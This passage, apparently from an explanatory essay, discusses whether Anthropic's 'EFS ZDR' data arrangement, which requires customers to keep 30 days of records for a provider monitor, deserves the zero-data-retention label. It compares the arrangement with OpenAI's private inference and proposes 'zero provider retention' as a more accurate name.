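Anthropic calls its new arrangement "EFS ZDR", even though it requires 30 days of records. The label is reasonable because ZDR has always been a promise about what the provider stores. A company with zero retention could already keep its own logs, and a broker generally had to. Who holds the data also matters a great deal to regulated customers. When eight members of a security group for large US banks worked with Anthropic on EFS, who would hold the data and the keys was among the first things they wanted to settle, according to Help Net Security. Under EFS, a thief who breaks into Anthropic's storage should find no copies of a customer's past conversations, and anyone seeking them in a lawsuit would normally have to demand them from the customer.

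The case against the label is that a customer with ordinary ZDR could choose to have no record, but under EFS it can't, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* shows. A law firm that wants a conversation deleted must still keep it for a month, and during that time a court could order the firm to preserve it. The records are also hard to describe as simply the customer's own logs, because they are kept for the provider's monitor and, if Exame is right about the protected format, the firm's staff can't open them directly.

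凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes both companies' systems as a move from promising not to look at customers' data to being technically unable to. Private inference may achieve this if outsiders can inspect its code and verify its hardware. On the evidence published so far, EFS and PSP do not, because customers still have to trust the provider or its cloud partner to run the monitor as described. "Zero provider retention" would be a more accurate name for EFS, because it means that Anthropic doesn't keep the conversation without implying that nobody does.
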